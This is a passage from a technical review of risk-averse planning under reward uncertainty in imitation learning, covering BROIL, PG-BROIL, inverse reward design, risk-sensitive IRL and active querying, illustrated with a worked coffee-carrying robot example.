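The satisficing learner was more consistent than its rival, although the rival had much higher acceptability on Hopper and HalfCheetah. A learner that inferred a reward from ranked demonstrations produced almost no acceptable trajectories on any task. In pole balancing, it kept the pole up nearly perfectly but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators did. Yet a version of that learner with the same features earned the highest true reward on Hopper, 2,657. A learner that pursues one inferred reward can therefore score very well on the true reward and still do worse than the demonstrators on some feature.

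Shah and colleagues also recorded non-experts playing Lunar Lander with a game controller. The players averaged 173 points and the main version of the satisficing learner scored 193, while every rival method scored below zero. The learner's other four versions scored between −487 and 6. The researchers don't report acceptability for the human demonstrations and didn't ask the players whether they would accept the robot's landings.

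## How should a machine act while it is unsure of the objective?

A robot can set out to beat a demonstration on every feature only if it knows which direction is better for each one. The coffee robot doesn't know this. Even with the right choice set, one 75% spill leaves it 78% sure that the user wants to avoid spilling, with a 22% chance that they want to spill, and it still has to carry the next cup. Suppose that it has two plans. The returns in this table and the other coffee figures below are our own:

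| Plan | Return under "avoid spilling" (78%) | Return under "spill" (22%) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup level | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Tilt it halfway | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

A robot that maximises expected return keeps the cup level. It would choose the same plan if it replaced its candidate rewards with their average, as Jonnavittula and Losey's robot did in the user study. Uncertainty about the reward therefore affects the robot's behaviour only by changing that average.

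### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average return in the worst given fraction of cases. Here each case is a candidate reward, weighted by its probability. In the worst 22% of cases the user wants to spill, so the level cup scores 0 and the half-tilted one 0.5. If the fraction is 50%, it also takes in some of the better cases, and the level cup scores 0.28/0.5, or 0.56. The general formula for an uncertain return $X$ is

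$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \left( \sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \sigma - X)\big] \right)$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the fraction, so $\alpha$ is 0.95 for the worst 5%.

A simpler measure, value at risk, is the return at the edge of the worst fraction of outcomes. It does not account for outcomes beyond that edge, so a 4% chance of scalding someone would not affect a value at risk set at 5%. It is also much harder to optimise.

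Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine conditional value at risk with expected return. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)]$$

where $R$ is the uncertain reward and $\psi$ measures performance, for example by the policy's return. At $\lambda = 1$ the robot considers only the average, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the worst cases. Linear programming can solve this problem, and on a laptop it took a few hundred seconds with thousands of states.

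With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and the tail set to the worst 22% of cases, keeping the cup level scores 0.39 and tilting it halfway scores 0.54. The robot therefore tilts it halfway, although it correctly believes that the user probably wants to keep the coffee in the cup. The true return falls from 1 to 0.6 because cautious planning brings back part of the mistake that the inference had corrected.

The robot would keep the cup level if $\lambda$ were above about 0.71. More evidence can also change its choice, depending on what fraction of the worst cases it guards against. After three demonstrations the robot is 98% sure that the user wants to avoid spilling. Keeping the cup level is now better in most of the worst 22% of cases, and it scores 0.94 against 0.59 for tilting. But a robot that guards against the worst 2% still tilts the cup, because tilting scores 0.55 against 0.49 for keeping it level.

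Brown and colleagues leave these settings to the designer because the right amount of caution depends on the job. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

### Worse than what?

Adding a constant to every plan's return under one possible reward can change which plan a cautious robot chooses, but not which plan has the highest expected return. Suppose the designer adds 1 to the return of every plan under "spill". This changes nobody's preferences, and the expected return is still 0.20 higher for the level cup. But the level cup now returns 1 under either reward, while the half-tilted one returns 0.6 under "avoid spilling" and 1.5 under "spill". The worst case is now "avoid spilling", so the cautious robot keeps the cup level.

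*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that rewards are relative, so a cautious planner needs a reference point. The paper tests three: the robot's starting state, the average features of its behaviour in training, and the other available trajectories. The training features worked best, probably because the test environments were so similar to the training ones.

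BROIL can use the demonstrator as the reference point. In this variant, $\psi$ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same candidate reward, so any added constant cancels out. The planner then guards against doing worse than the demonstrator, which is sensible if the demonstrator is good.

With the coffee user as the reference, the result is less sensible. Suppose that the user's own trip, which spills 75%, returns 0.25 under "avoid spilling" and 0.75 under "spill", and that the robot can also copy it:

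| Plan | Gain over the user, "avoid spilling" | Gain over the user, "spill" | Expected gain | Worst 22% | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup level | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.42 | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| Tilt it halfway | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.22 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Copy the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot copies the user and spills 75% of the coffee, because copying guarantees that it does no worse than the user. It would depart from the demonstration only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.53.

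### A worn machine and an ambiguous route

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems, the first of which had no demonstrations. In it, a factory machine passes through four stages of wear, and at each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. The researchers drew 2,000 possible rewards and planned for the worst 1%. The policy never replaced anything with $\lambda$ at 1, but with $\lambda$ at 0 it always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes did so at the two stages before. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved the worst cases while slightly lowering expected return.

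In the second problem, a single demonstration on a grid suggested that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The demonstration didn't cover one corner, from which the shortest way out crossed red squares. The variant that used the demonstrator as its reference avoided red entirely when $\lambda$ was low. The variant without a reference took a shortcut through one red square even at $\lambda = 0$, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer white squares.

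BROIL had a higher expected return and better worst cases than both maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a method that plans only for the worst possible reward. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had used for planning. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL optimises what it is meant to optimise, but not that a person with one particular reward would prefer the result. The researchers also say that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

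### From linear programs to neural networks

BROIL's linear program needs a list of states and a known model of what actions do. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduced PG-BROIL, which needs neither. It improves a policy in small steps, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy currently does worst. When $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the extra weight goes to the worst 5% of cases, those reward functions count 4.8 times as much as they would from their probability alone.

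The researchers ranked a few pairs of demonstrations and compared PG-BROIL with a learner that used the same posterior but maximised the average reward:

| Task | Measure | Average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reaching with an arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
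| Reaching with an arm | Steps in an area of unknown value | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the rubbish task, the average reward gave the robot about as much for being in the permitted area as for collecting rubbish, so it had little reason to collect any. Some candidate rewards penalised being in that area, so a policy that also had to do well under those needed to keep collecting. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and the other methods scored at most 1.7.

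For the rubbish task and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best value of $\lambda$ they tried, but a designer who didn't know the true reward could not choose it that way. Training could also become unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero. In one navigation task, the policy for $\lambda = 0$ performed worse than the policy for $\lambda = 0.2$ even in the worst cases it was supposed to improve.

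### A written reward is also only evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply cautious planning to a reward that a designer has written. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward as written may drive through the lava.

Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants in the environment she had in mind. If her true weights are $\theta^*$, the probability that she writes the weights $\tilde\theta$ is

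$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \theta^* \cdot \Phi(\tilde\theta)\big)$$

where $\Phi(\tilde\theta)$ is the average of the features when a robot follows $\tilde\theta$ in the training environment. There is no lava in training, so this average contains none. A true reward that hates lava therefore explains what Alice wrote as well as one that ignores it, and both remain plausible.

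This formula also assumes a choice set, which contains the rewards Alice could have written. Summing over all of them is impractical, so the researchers tried two approximations. One used a random sample of rewards. The other treated Alice's reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The robot then samples several reward functions from its posterior and looks for the trajectory whose worst-case reward is highest. It can pick one worst reward function for the whole trajectory or a new one at each step. Picking at each step is more cautious, and it was also more reliable in the researchers' tests, because no single sampled function had to assign low reward to every kind of terrain.

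"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were also 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. The cautious robot avoided the lava and went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

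In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no feature for lava. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, the robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the reward depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, whether lava or a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. The designers in their tests were also simulated, and the model assumes that errors are random, so the tests don't cover a designer who makes the same mistake every time.

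### Caution needs a plausible alternative

Cautious planning can limit the damage from a wrong inference, but only if the inference still gives the truth some probability. For example, the robot that wrongly assumes all five outcomes were open to the coffee user gives "avoid spilling" a probability of 8% after one demonstration. Suppose it can also empty the cup, which returns 0 if the user wants to avoid spilling and 1 if they want to spill. If the robot gives equal weight to the expected return and the average return in the worst 5% of cases, emptying the cup scores 0.46 and tilting it halfway scores 0.50, so it tilts the cup halfway and some of the coffee is saved.

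After three demonstrations, the robot assigns "avoid spilling" a probability of 0.06%. Emptying the cup now scores 0.99, and the robot pours everything out even though it plans cautiously. If the robot had instead underestimated the choice set, and the user had done their best, the true reward would still be plausible and a cautious planner could take it into account.

Researchers now apply related forms of caution to language models. Developers commonly train these models on a reward learned from people's judgements of their answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) studies a rule that generates several answers and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. For example, an answer with an estimated reward of 0.7 and a margin of 0.1 would beat one with 0.8 and a margin of 0.3, because its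 lower bound is 0.6 rather than 0.5.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a model to maximise the average reward of its worst answers. Like BROIL, it uses conditional value at risk, but it applies the measure across different answers scored by one reward function, rather than across different possible reward functions. This protects against an occasional bad answer, but not against a reward function that scores answers wrongly.

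### When the person is the cautious one

The demonstrator may dislike risk too. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues infer that attitude from behaviour. They assume that a person has a set of probability distributions in mind and judges each action by its expected cost under the worst of them. The set contains only the true distribution if the person is risk-neutral, and every possible distribution if the person always prepares for the worst. The learner starts with all possible distributions and uses each observed action to rule some out.

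Ten people tested the method in a driving game. They used a joystick to follow another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the car randomly chose one of five manoeuvres, including a rare sudden slowdown. Some players dropped back just before each choice and then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout. The learner trained on one minute of each person's driving and predicted the next.

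It predicted the distance to the car ahead more accurately than a risk-neutral learner for eight of the ten people. For the most cautious player, its error was 6.7, compared with 9.1 for the risk-neutral learner. But for another player, its error was 11.6 compared with 5.6, because it had ruled out almost nothing. That result nearly cancels the improvement for other players, so the average errors over all ten people are 5.9 and 6.0.

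Majumdar and colleagues' learner may misclassify a false belief as caution. They suggest that the most cautious player may have overestimated how much the car ahead would slow down. BROIL's caution comes from the robot's uncertainty about the reward rather than from an attempt to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk. It would be the same for a reckless driver and a nervous one if their demonstrations produced the same posterior.

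### Asking the person

A cautious robot gives up some return on every trip, but asking the user one question may settle what they want. To decide when to ask, the robot needs to estimate how much its current plan could lose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample rewards from the posterior and calculate how far the robot's policy falls short of the best policy under each one. They then take the loss that only 5% of the samples exceed and add a margin because the number of samples is limited.

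They compared this bound with an older one on 200 random grids with perfect demonstrators:

| Demonstrations | New bound on the loss | Older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.5 |

No policy in these grids could lose more than 10, so the older bound ruled out nothing. The older bound would have required 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's result from a single demonstration. The true loss was within the new bound in 98% of cases.

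The new bound depends on how accurately the learner models the person. When a fifth of the demonstrator's actions were random, a learner with beta set to 50 often set the bound too low because it treated the errors as preferences. With beta between 1 and 10, the bound was reliable again.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the bound to choose questions. The robot calculates the bound for every possible starting state, asks what to do in the state where it is highest, and stops asking when it is below a chosen threshold in every state. In one example, the robot doesn't ask about an unfamiliar kind of square that every route from its position must cross, because the answer couldn't change what it does. In simulated grids, this method reduced the loss faster than asking at random or asking where the best action was most uncertain.

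The robot can also perform a trajectory and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. Choosing such a trajectory took a hundredth of a second, while an earlier method took more than 14 minutes but learned more from each answer.

Both kinds of planning and questioning need a posterior, which is slow to compute in large problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by first learning a distribution over the long-term value of each action. The method can then calculate a reward from those values in one step, whereas calculating the values from a reward requires solving a whole planning problem. It worked on two Atari games, a highway simulator and Lunar Lander, and the researchers used it both for cautious policies and for choosing questions. Its likelihood still compares each action with every other available action,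 so it would misinterpret a person's limitations in the same way the standard learner does.

Other recent work is about which demonstrations to request. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a method, with theoretical guarantees, for requesting whole trajectories from people who make random errors. It also shows that an earlier rule for choosing what to request can prevent learning altogether. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses the environment in which the expert gives the next demonstration. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward. In the coffee example, the learner could give the user a better joystick, which would show whether they spill by choice.

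Requesting more demonstrations with the same joystick could make matters worse. The robot that assumes all five outcomes plans to empty the cup. After one demonstration, it estimates an 8% chance that this would lose the maximum return of 1, so it asks for help if it uses a bound that ignores only the worst 5%. If it requests another demonstration, the user spills 75% again. The estimated chance falls to 0.7%, the bound falls to zero, and the robot stops asking and empties the cup. If it had instead shown the user a trip that emptied the cup and asked for a judgement, the user could have marked the trip as bad without needing to carry a cup more skilfully.
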